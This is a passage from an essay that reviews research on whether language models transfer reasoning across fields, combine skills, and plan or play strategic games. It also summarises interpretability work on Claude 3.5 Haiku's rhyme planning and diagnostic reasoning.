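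Another copy trained on all six fields at once, with 3,000 problems from each. It did about as well in every field as the specialist for that field, and sometimes better. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' worry that tasks compete for space in a network, at least for six fields. But the coverage explanation also predicts this result, because the model had trained on every field in which it did well.

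Other experiments have found some surprisingly large transfer. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on games raised its algebra score from 24 to 46 percent. But when they trained the same model on some games and tested it on one it had not seen, its accuracy rose only from 0 to 3.3 percent. It would be strange for a skill learned from games to help so much in algebra and so little in a new game. The model was rewarded partly for giving answers in the right format, so it may mostly have learned how to present an answer.

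Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles and hurt coding. They started with Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after pretraining but before it was trained to follow instructions. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average score on two puzzle tests rose from 9 to 24 percent, while its average on two coding tests fell from 67 to 61 percent. Training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, reduced the coding average to 30 percent.

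These averages combine uneven results. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on one coding test from 70 to 82 percent but lowered it on the other from 65 to 39, although both tests involve writing short programs. On one of the puzzle tests, the score rose from 0.3 to 21 percent. But the version of Qwen that already follows instructions scored 31.5 percent on it with no extra training, and training on mathematics lowered that slightly. The original model probably did badly on this test more because it failed to answer in the required form than because it lacked logic. Both versions improved on the other puzzle test, which is about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Their scores rose from 18 to 27 percent and from 10 to 25 percent, which is better evidence that some reasoning carried over.

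*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to carry their gains over to other fields. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate a larger model's written solutions, and another learned by reinforcement, with feedback only on whether its own answers were right.

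The copies trained by imitation improved at mathematics but got worse at many other tasks. One copy's score for following instructions dropped from 69 to 42 percent, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 70 percent. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and so changes it less. Imitation shifts the model towards someone else's way of writing, even on tasks where its own way was better.

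| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Games | Abstract grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics | Coding | 67.5 | 60.6 |
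| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 |
| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | Mathematics | Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Huan and colleagues, reinforcement | Mathematics | Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Huan and colleagues also tested planning, and the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent after reinforcement learning on mathematics. This gain may not reflect a component shared by planning and mathematics. The imitators, which had lost other abilities, scored slightly higher still, and 10.7 percent is so low that the original model may have answered in a form that the marking program couldn't read. The planning test also dominates the paper's measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reasoning tests outside mathematics, the measure is about 80 percent with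 the planning test and about 15 percent without it, calculated from the published scores.

In a more recent experiment with a newer model, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge or writing database queries. Performance improved in nine of the twelve combinations of training on one field and testing on another. Training on mathematics improved performance in all three other fields, and raised general knowledge scores by at least 25.9 points. Training on the other fields helped mathematics less reliably, and training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by up to 4.0 points.

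The words "at least" and "up to" are needed because each result is a guaranteed minimum. Zhu and colleagues calculate an accuracy that the model almost certainly reaches on new problems, and compare it with the original model's score. With 4,096 test problems, 64 answers to each and 95 percent confidence, their formula puts the minimum below the measured score by

(1 + √(1/64)) × √(ln 40 / (2 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.024,

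or 2.4 points. The model's measured loss in mathematics was therefore probably only about 1.6 points. Database queries seem to be an isolated skill in the other direction too, because no training in another field gave a guaranteed accuracy above 13 percent on them.

In *MEDCALC-R1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on nearly 10,000 medical calculations, such as working out a drug dose from a patient's record. The model first imitated worked examples and then learned by reinforcement. Its score rose by 3.1 points on school arithmetic problems and by 6.1 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If this was the commonly used 198-question version of GPQA, the gain is about 12 more correct answers, some of which could be luck.

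This is encouraging, but it is fairly near transfer, because arithmetic and much of science also involve choosing a formula and calculating correctly. The gains within medicine were very uneven, even between tasks a doctor would consider closely related. Accuracy on drug doses rose from 0 to 87.5 percent, while accuracy on scoring the severity of an illness fell from 16 to 9 percent.

### Skills the model already had

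The main difficulty with these experiments is that reinforcement learning may bring out knowledge from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation, instead of creating a skill that the model can use across fields. Suppose a model knows a lot of algebra but often stops before finishing a problem. Training on games rewards it for finishing, and its algebra score goes up, although it has learned no new mathematics.

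Cheng and colleagues review studies that improved models' mathematics with random or wrong rewards, or by training on a single example. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. These methods often work well on Qwen models and much less well on other families. Most of the transfer experiments used Qwen, so their results may not hold for other models. Stojanovski and colleagues gave similar mathematics training to two models of the same size. On a standard mathematics test, Qwen's score rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent, while that of Meta's Llama rose only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent.

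Zhu and colleagues incidentally provide another clue. To get their guarantees, they had to compress everything the model learned in training. After the mathematics training, the whole difference between the trained model and the original takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. Yet that difference raised the model's score by at least 25.9 points on a general knowledge test that includes medical and legal questions. A kilobyte is too small to hold much medicine or law, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge.

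A kilobyte is enough to hold a useful habit, such as working through the options before choosing one, or an instruction about format. The mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the model to put its final answer in a box, while the other two tests did not. Part of the largest gain in the experiment may therefore come from the model boxing its answers more reliably.

One way to look for elicitation is to give the original model many attempts. If it has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

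1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has about a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate from 5 to 50 percent, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. If the original model still fails after many attempts and the trained model succeeds, training has probably added a new ability.

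Cheng and colleagues ran this test on models from larger versions of their mixed training, which used 92,000 problems. On hard competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, both sizes of trained model solved some that the original models did not. The training data included such puzzles, so the training seems to have taught the models something new within a field, but this is not evidence of transfer between fields. The results depend on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's answers.

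Tool use is a better candidate for a skill that models can learn in one field and carry to another. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models write and run short programs while answering questions. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60 percent without this tool and 52 percent with it on a set of questions that includes physics, business and biology. After training with the tool on mathematics alone, it scored 74 percent. The model probably learned when a program is worth writing and how to use the result, skills that are much the same in chemistry as in mathematics. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, which the researchers also rewarded.

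Elicitation is compatible with the shared-ability explanation, since a habit of working step by step or checking an answer is a shared component if the model uses it everywhere. But such a habit is a limited component, closer to Davies's idea of removing a common deficit than to a general faculty of planning. It would help a model that had read widely about medicine and warfare do better at both, but it would help little in a field the model knew nothing about.

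All of these models are also small, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues point out that the models people use are often orders of magnitude larger. One of their examples has 397 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the model they trained from the same Qwen3.5 family. Transfer might be stronger or weaker in larger models. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is a reason to take the pattern seriously but is only weak evidence about models many times larger.

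### More combinations than examples

Professional work usually requires several skills at once. An analyst building a malicious file, for example, has to understand the file's format, do arithmetic on lengths and predict what the program that reads it will do with each byte. A model could learn each skill from examples of that skill, as the coverage explanation says, and still need a general ability to combine them.

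Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal made an influential theoretical case for such an ability in 2023. The core of it is a matter of counting. Suppose that text draws on 1,000 basic skills, and that a typical passage requires five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 ≈ 8 trillion.

A trillion words of training text contain only 10 billion passages of 100 words. Even if no two passages used the same set of skills, the text would include about one set in 800. A model that can handle most of the sets must therefore be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

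The theory also explains why a model would reach that point. Arora and Goyal argued that as a model gets better at predicting text, its competence at combinations of skills grows at the same rate as its competence at single skills, according to *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But the theory doesn't identify the basic skills or explain how a model combines them. The count also treats all sets of skills as equally important, while people may use a small fraction of them repeatedly. A doctor combines interpreting blood tests with knowledge of drugs every day, but seldom with knowledge of river currents. Training data could cover most of the combinations that matter in existing jobs and hardly any of those that a new job would need.

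Liu and colleagues looked for signs that models learn to combine simple skills during pretraining. They tested copies of open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, saved at roughly regular intervals. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals. Others chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a combined task no earlier than its two parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in three before both. If the three tasks emerged in random order, the combined one would come last only a third of the time, so chance does not explain the pattern. The pattern fits the idea that models build complex skills from simple ones, although harder tasks would tend to come later anyway. The 22 exceptions suggest that models sometimes learn a combined task directly rather than by combining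 its parts.

Different models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on ordinary language. If the amount of relevant training material determined when a model learned each task, these two orders should probably have differed more. But the tasks are tiny, and even a collection of code contains plenty of English.

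### Teaching models to combine skills

Training experiments can more directly test whether a model can combine skills, because researchers can make sure the model has each skill but has never been trained on the combination. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented operations on strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a word and g removes its vowels. A model that can do both separately should be able to turn "planet" into "tenalp" and then "tnlp".

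Yuan and colleagues first taught a model separate operations, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two operations. It could also combine operations in a different kind of task after learning only that task's separate operations. Training the model to predict the text of worked examples, using the same data, produced none of these results.

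This is some of the best evidence from the training experiments for a reusable ability. It closely matches the argument's third and fourth steps, since the model reused a general skill once someone had supplied the basic knowledge of a new field. Because the operations were invented, the result is also harder to explain as memory from pretraining. But the two tasks were artificial, and chaining operations in a given order is much easier than deciding which operations a problem needs.

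Later results are less encouraging about whether models can learn to combine skills without earlier examples of doing so. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small problems in which each answer feeds into the next. It reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chains of three to five problems, but only if its earlier training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not improve at all, even though it could solve the separate problems. The paper notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning works by strengthening successful attempts, and a model that never completes a chain has none to strengthen.

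Results in mathematics are also mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught separately, and the models often reached accuracies above 69 percent on each. For almost all pairs, except those with closely related skills, the models then failed on problems that needed both skills at once. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

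Training on combined problems seems to work better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs also helped with chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of the three-part problems, compared with 40 percent after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 percent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. It therefore recommends training models on whole multi-step tasks as well as on single skills. If that advice is right, a model that knows all the separate parts of an officer's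 job may still need practice at planning whole operations.

Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, the number game that made models worse at coding when Li and colleagues trained them on it. After reinforcement learning, the models could use more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. They first learned balanced solutions such as (8 − 5) × (4 + 3) = 21, which split the problem into two small tasks of equal size.

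Solutions that keep nesting to the right, such as 20 − (6 ÷ (5 − 3)) = 17, remained difficult. A model that writes from left to right has to write the 20 before working out what to subtract from it, so the difficulty may be a small failure of planning. Choosing a site for a river crossing is similar, because the right choice depends on what comes after it.

Adding examples of each component skill to a prompt, without further training, can make a model worse at combining the skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on invented notation. The models saw examples in which a star before two words meant "replace each with its opposite", examples in which a hash sign after them meant "swap them", and a few examples that used both signs. With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

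The models usually did worse when given more examples of the separate operations, although more examples of the combined task helped. The average accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 7.5 percent when the number of examples of each separate operation rose from 2 to 30. Models often did just one of the two operations, as if they had matched the question to the most common kind of example. Most of the models were already old when they were tested, and one of the newer ones was less affected, so current models may well do better.

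The failure still matters to the idea that people can supply a field's knowledge in a handbook. Examples that showed the intermediate steps didn't reliably solve the problem either, because a model could apply a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined one with the missing steps marked. A handbook for river crossings might need to explain where each technique belongs in the operation, as well as how to carry it out.

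## Tests of planning and strategy outside familiar settings

Researchers can also test for a general planning ability by keeping a problem's structure and removing everything familiar about it. If the actions are given meaningless names, a model that works out what each action makes possible should still find a plan, while one that mostly recalls plans from similar texts should fail. Researchers can use this method without knowing what was in the training data. They have also used a version of it on medical questions.

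### The same problem in two vocabularies

Most of these tests use toy blocks. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. A state is a list of facts. In the starting state, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear, and the hand is empty.

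The hand has four actions, with rules like those that *RLPE* (2026), a paper about writing prompts, reproduces from a standard test:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes | Meaningless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X | wug |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is on the table and clear, hand is empty | dax |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is not clear, hand is empty | blick |
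| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X, Y is clear | fep |

It is tempting to put A on B as soon as C is out of the way. That achieves half the goal but blocks the other half, because the hand can't pick up B while A is on it. The tower has to go up from the bottom:

| Step | Ordinary names | Meaningless names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | fep r q | Hand holds C |
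| 2 | Put down C | dax r | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | wug s | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | blick s r | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | wug q | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | blick q s | A is on B, which is on C |

In the disguised version, A, B and C become q, s and r, "on" becomes "lerk", "on the table" becomes "tov", "clear" becomes "mip" and "hand is empty" becomes "zan". The problem starts with lerk r q, tov q, tov s, mip r, mip s and zan, and the goal is lerk q s and lerk s r. To fep r from q requires lerk r q, mip r and zan. Three blocks allow only 22 states, so a patient person could solve the problem on paper without knowing it was about blocks.

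### From PlanBench to competition problems

Early language models did badly on such problems. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Its "Mystery" version replaces the names with misleading English words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5 percent of the plain problems but did very badly on the Mystery version. The paper interprets this as a sign that such models retrieve something close to a remembered plan.

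*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. Earlier models had solved only a few percent of the disguised problems.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems of each of eight kinds from a 2023 competition for planning programs. These kinds included running a lift, pushing boxes around a grid and stacking up to 477 blocks. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The researchers compared them with classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible states, and gave these planners 30 minutes for each problem. The planners were LAMA, a common standard of comparison, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for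 finding any valid plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Random names don't affect the planners, and they had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even on puzzles it didn't recognise. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their rules alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. With random names, it lost seven of 104 problems in the recognised group and seven of 141 in the other. If its success depended on remembering the puzzles, random names should have hurt it most in the group it didn't recognise. This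 is good evidence that the model can plan from rules that it doesn't connect with any puzzle it knows.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability is uneven, though. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do especially well when a plan repeats the same few actions. The planners are uneven too, so the models' unevenness is only weak evidence against a general ability. The planners typically solve problems in seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of chips.

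Weaker models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 block problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with ordinary names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same, so only the wording can explain the drop. In tests in *EvoPlan* (2026), language models that planned directly solved none of the renamed block problems.

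Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, went further than changing names. They rewrote block problems as rules for moving points around a network of arrows, which removes any hint of towers. Their test model, Gemini 3 Pro, had to dig target blocks out of separate stacks and build a tower from them. Each block in the way costs two actions, as does each target except the one at the bottom of the new tower, so the shortest plan has

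2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (targets − 1)

steps. In one problem, seven blocks covered one target and three covered the other, which makes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

Gemini solved some problems with more than 100 targets. In the network version, it began to fail at about 90 targets and failed consistently above 150. When it succeeded, it wrote about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. This suggests it was working through the plan step by step.

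Bohnet and colleagues also say that Gemini's plans were almost perfectly efficient, but their own figures seem inconsistent with this. Gemini solved about 58 percent of the problems that varied the number of targets, and found the shortest plan for only 21 percent. The problems are also easier than their size suggests, because digging out one target never gets in the way of digging out another. When each stack held two targets, Gemini solved about as many problems but found the shortest plan for only 10 percent.

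### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a much more pessimistic result in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles and made each one harder by adding pieces. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small versions, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond a certain size.

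One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. In the second, red and blue checkers must swap sides by sliding and jumping. In the third, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth used blocks, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at anywhere from 4 to 30 blocks, depending on how random its answers were.

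| Puzzle | Approximate size at collapse | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 discs | 255 |
| Checkers | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. This suggests that in those two puzzles the models struggled mainly to carry out a long procedure accurately, rather than to find one.

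Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that some of the river puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no solution exists, yet the test counted every such puzzle as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of room to write down their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution with N discs takes

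10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

tokens. That is 2,550 tokens for eight discs, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen, and the models' limit was 64,000. The limit therefore can't explain a collapse at eight discs, as Lawsen acknowledged after correcting an earlier calculation. Lawsen's revised explanation was that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

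In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi problems. The collapses remained because they had occurred at smaller sizes. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which doesn't look like an attempt to shorten the answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most eight discs to avoid the dispute about length, and still found a limit of about seven or eight discs for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

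Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but the output limit doesn't explain the main result. Still, small errors that compound, as in LeCun's argument about long tasks, could cause a sudden collapse without any breakdown in a model's reasoning. With a 1 percent chance of error per move, a model would solve five discs (31 moves) in 73 percent of attempts but eight discs (255 moves) in only 8 percent.

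The river crossing is harder to explain this way. Claude almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. The coverage explanation predicts this result, but the result also fits a weak general ability to plan, because the river crossing requires looking ahead, while a simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi.

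These models are now old. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report similar collapses across nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models can probably handle larger puzzles, but may still have a limit.

### Writing a program that plans

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and compare a model that uses one to a student who hands in a computer's answer to a mathematics exam. This objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi because it is a standard textbook exercise.

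It applies much less to an experiment with randomly generated problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on hidden formulas made of many terms, each of which can flip an answer between 0 and 1. The models saw the first terms of a formula and 32 examples of inputs and answers, and had to identify the next term. A model must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example, then remove that contribution. Adding known terms makes the calculation longer but requires no new idea. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

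| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol without code | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code came from overloaded servers. In another test, with two smaller Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues let each model solve one step by running a program, then had it solve the next step without running anything. The successful program was still in view, but both models were right less than 1 percent of the time. Knowing what the program should do was not enough without running it.

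This task is exact calculation rather than planning, but long plans also require carefully tracking a changing state. A model that tracks the blocks itself has to get every step right as it writes, whereas one that writes a planning program has to describe the states, actions and goal correctly only once. Ordinary software can then search for as long as necessary.

Researchers already combine language models with search algorithms. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), language models write Python code that guides a classical planner's search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach et al., 2025), a model turns a game's written rules into a program, which a search algorithm uses to choose moves. This approach is rather like the General Problem Solver, except that a model does the preparation that people once did by hand for each kind of problem.

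Planning by program may be good enough for the argument about professional work, since an employer would care little whether the model or its software did the searching. But the method works only if someone can write down the rules. The code analyst can run the image viewer itself and see what a malicious file does. The staff officer can calculate how long a bridge takes to build, but has no program that reliably predicts what the defender will do.

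### Chess, poker and bargaining

Blocks don't respond to a plan, so strategy needs different tests. General models are surprisingly weak at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, reached a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player. Chess ratings predict that a player rated R₁ will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

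points per game against a player rated R₂. Against a master rated 2,200, o3 would be expected to score about one point in 4,000 games, and specialised chess programs are much stronger than any master.

Neither explanation of AI's breadth fits this result well. Chess is one of the best-documented games, so reading about a field apparently doesn't guarantee skill in it. If o3 had a general ability to plan, that wasn't enough either. Specialised chess programs get their strength from search or from enormous amounts of practice.

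Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and other models at two-player poker against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that approximates an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat in the long run. The models had improved greatly in recent years, but all were still far worse than the program. One weakness was reasoning about what they couldn't see.

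*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave three models detailed written rules for playing poker, with no extra training, and this cut their losses by 49 to 61 percent. With the rules, GPT-5.5 lost 57 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand against the same specialised program, which implies that it lost roughly 110 to 150 without them. Slumbot, a specialised program that won a computer poker championship in 2018, loses about 194 against it.

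This is some of the best support so far for the argument's fourth step, that people can supply a field's knowledge in documents. The rules alone made a weak strategy, so the model must have contributed something. But the rules were detailed instructions about how to act, and whoever wrote them had already done much of the strategic thinking. A general handbook on poker might have helped much less.

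Models compare better with people in negotiation, which mostly consists of talking. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used bargaining exercises from an elite business school's courses, and one leading model did at least as well as trained business students. These results don't show that models are better at bargaining than at poker, because the bargaining comparison was with students rather than professional negotiators, and the poker comparison was with a specialised program that plays better than nearly any human. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, a system reached human level in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning module, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) recounts.

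### Whether better models are better strategists

If strategy drew on the same ability as other work, the models with the best general scores should also win the most games. This seems roughly true across model generations. In *LLM CHESS*, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini models were mostly stronger than the older o3-mini ones.

The evidence for a shared ability is less clear among models of the same age. Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, ranks models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game about detecting liars. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all three. Because the games are quite different, that could be a sign of a shared ability. But Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two, still outranked every other company's models, so something about how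 Google trains its models may matter more than general ability. Burnham similarly found that Claude models had a profile of their own.

In *PokerSkill*, Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than the older Opus 4.6, but the margin of error for the newer model was ±64, far larger than the difference of 7. No study seems to have correlated models' rankings in games with their general scores. Such a study would need many models of similar age, for the same reason the analyses of benchmarks do.

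Models still recognize patterns well when the words change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, could identify Sokoban from the form of its rules. The best models can still plan too, although they make small errors in long plans unless they can run code. The evidence for strategy is weaker, because models have done best when someone supplied the strategic advice or when their opponents were students. All these games also have fixed rules and a stated aim. Even war games may lack these, and an officer may first have to decide whether an objective, such as the far bank of a river, is worth taking.

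## What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can also look for shared mechanisms directly, because they can read and change every number that a model computes. They have found many parts that models reuse, but most of these do something much narrower than planning or strategy.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A language model turns each piece of text into thousands of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Many of these numbers come from units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. Each of these patterns, called a feature, stands for one thing.

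Suppose a model has two neurons. Text about pregnancy raises both by 3, while text about bridges raises the first by 3 and lowers the second by 3. Their sum is then 6 for pregnancy and 0 for bridges, so it can serve as a pregnancy feature. The first minus the second can serve as a bridge feature. A researcher can switch on the pregnancy feature by adding the same amount to both neurons.

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another to produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California,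 and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, so Haiku seems to have both worked out the answer and recalled it by association, and both explanations of AI's breadth could be partly true even of a single answer.

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. Researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates much of the original but uses features that are easier to read (30 million for Haiku). They trace the links between features in the replacement model, then intervene in the original to check whether the links are real.

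### A rhyme, a diagnosis and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of that line, which suggests that it doesn't wait until the end of a line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku ended the line in "habit" instead. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" as Haiku continued a random sample of 25 poems, and it ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

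This is planning on a very small scale, because Haiku chooses words that lead to a target a few words ahead. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

The medical example is closer to professional work. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain below her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Haiku had to pick one other symptom to ask about, and it picked visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

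Haiku was therefore using possible diagnoses to choose its question. Elstein found that both novices and experts use this method, so using it doesn't show that a diagnostician is good. The case was also a textbook example. When the patient was a breathless man with swollen ankles, Haiku asked about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was trying to distinguish between two heart conditions.

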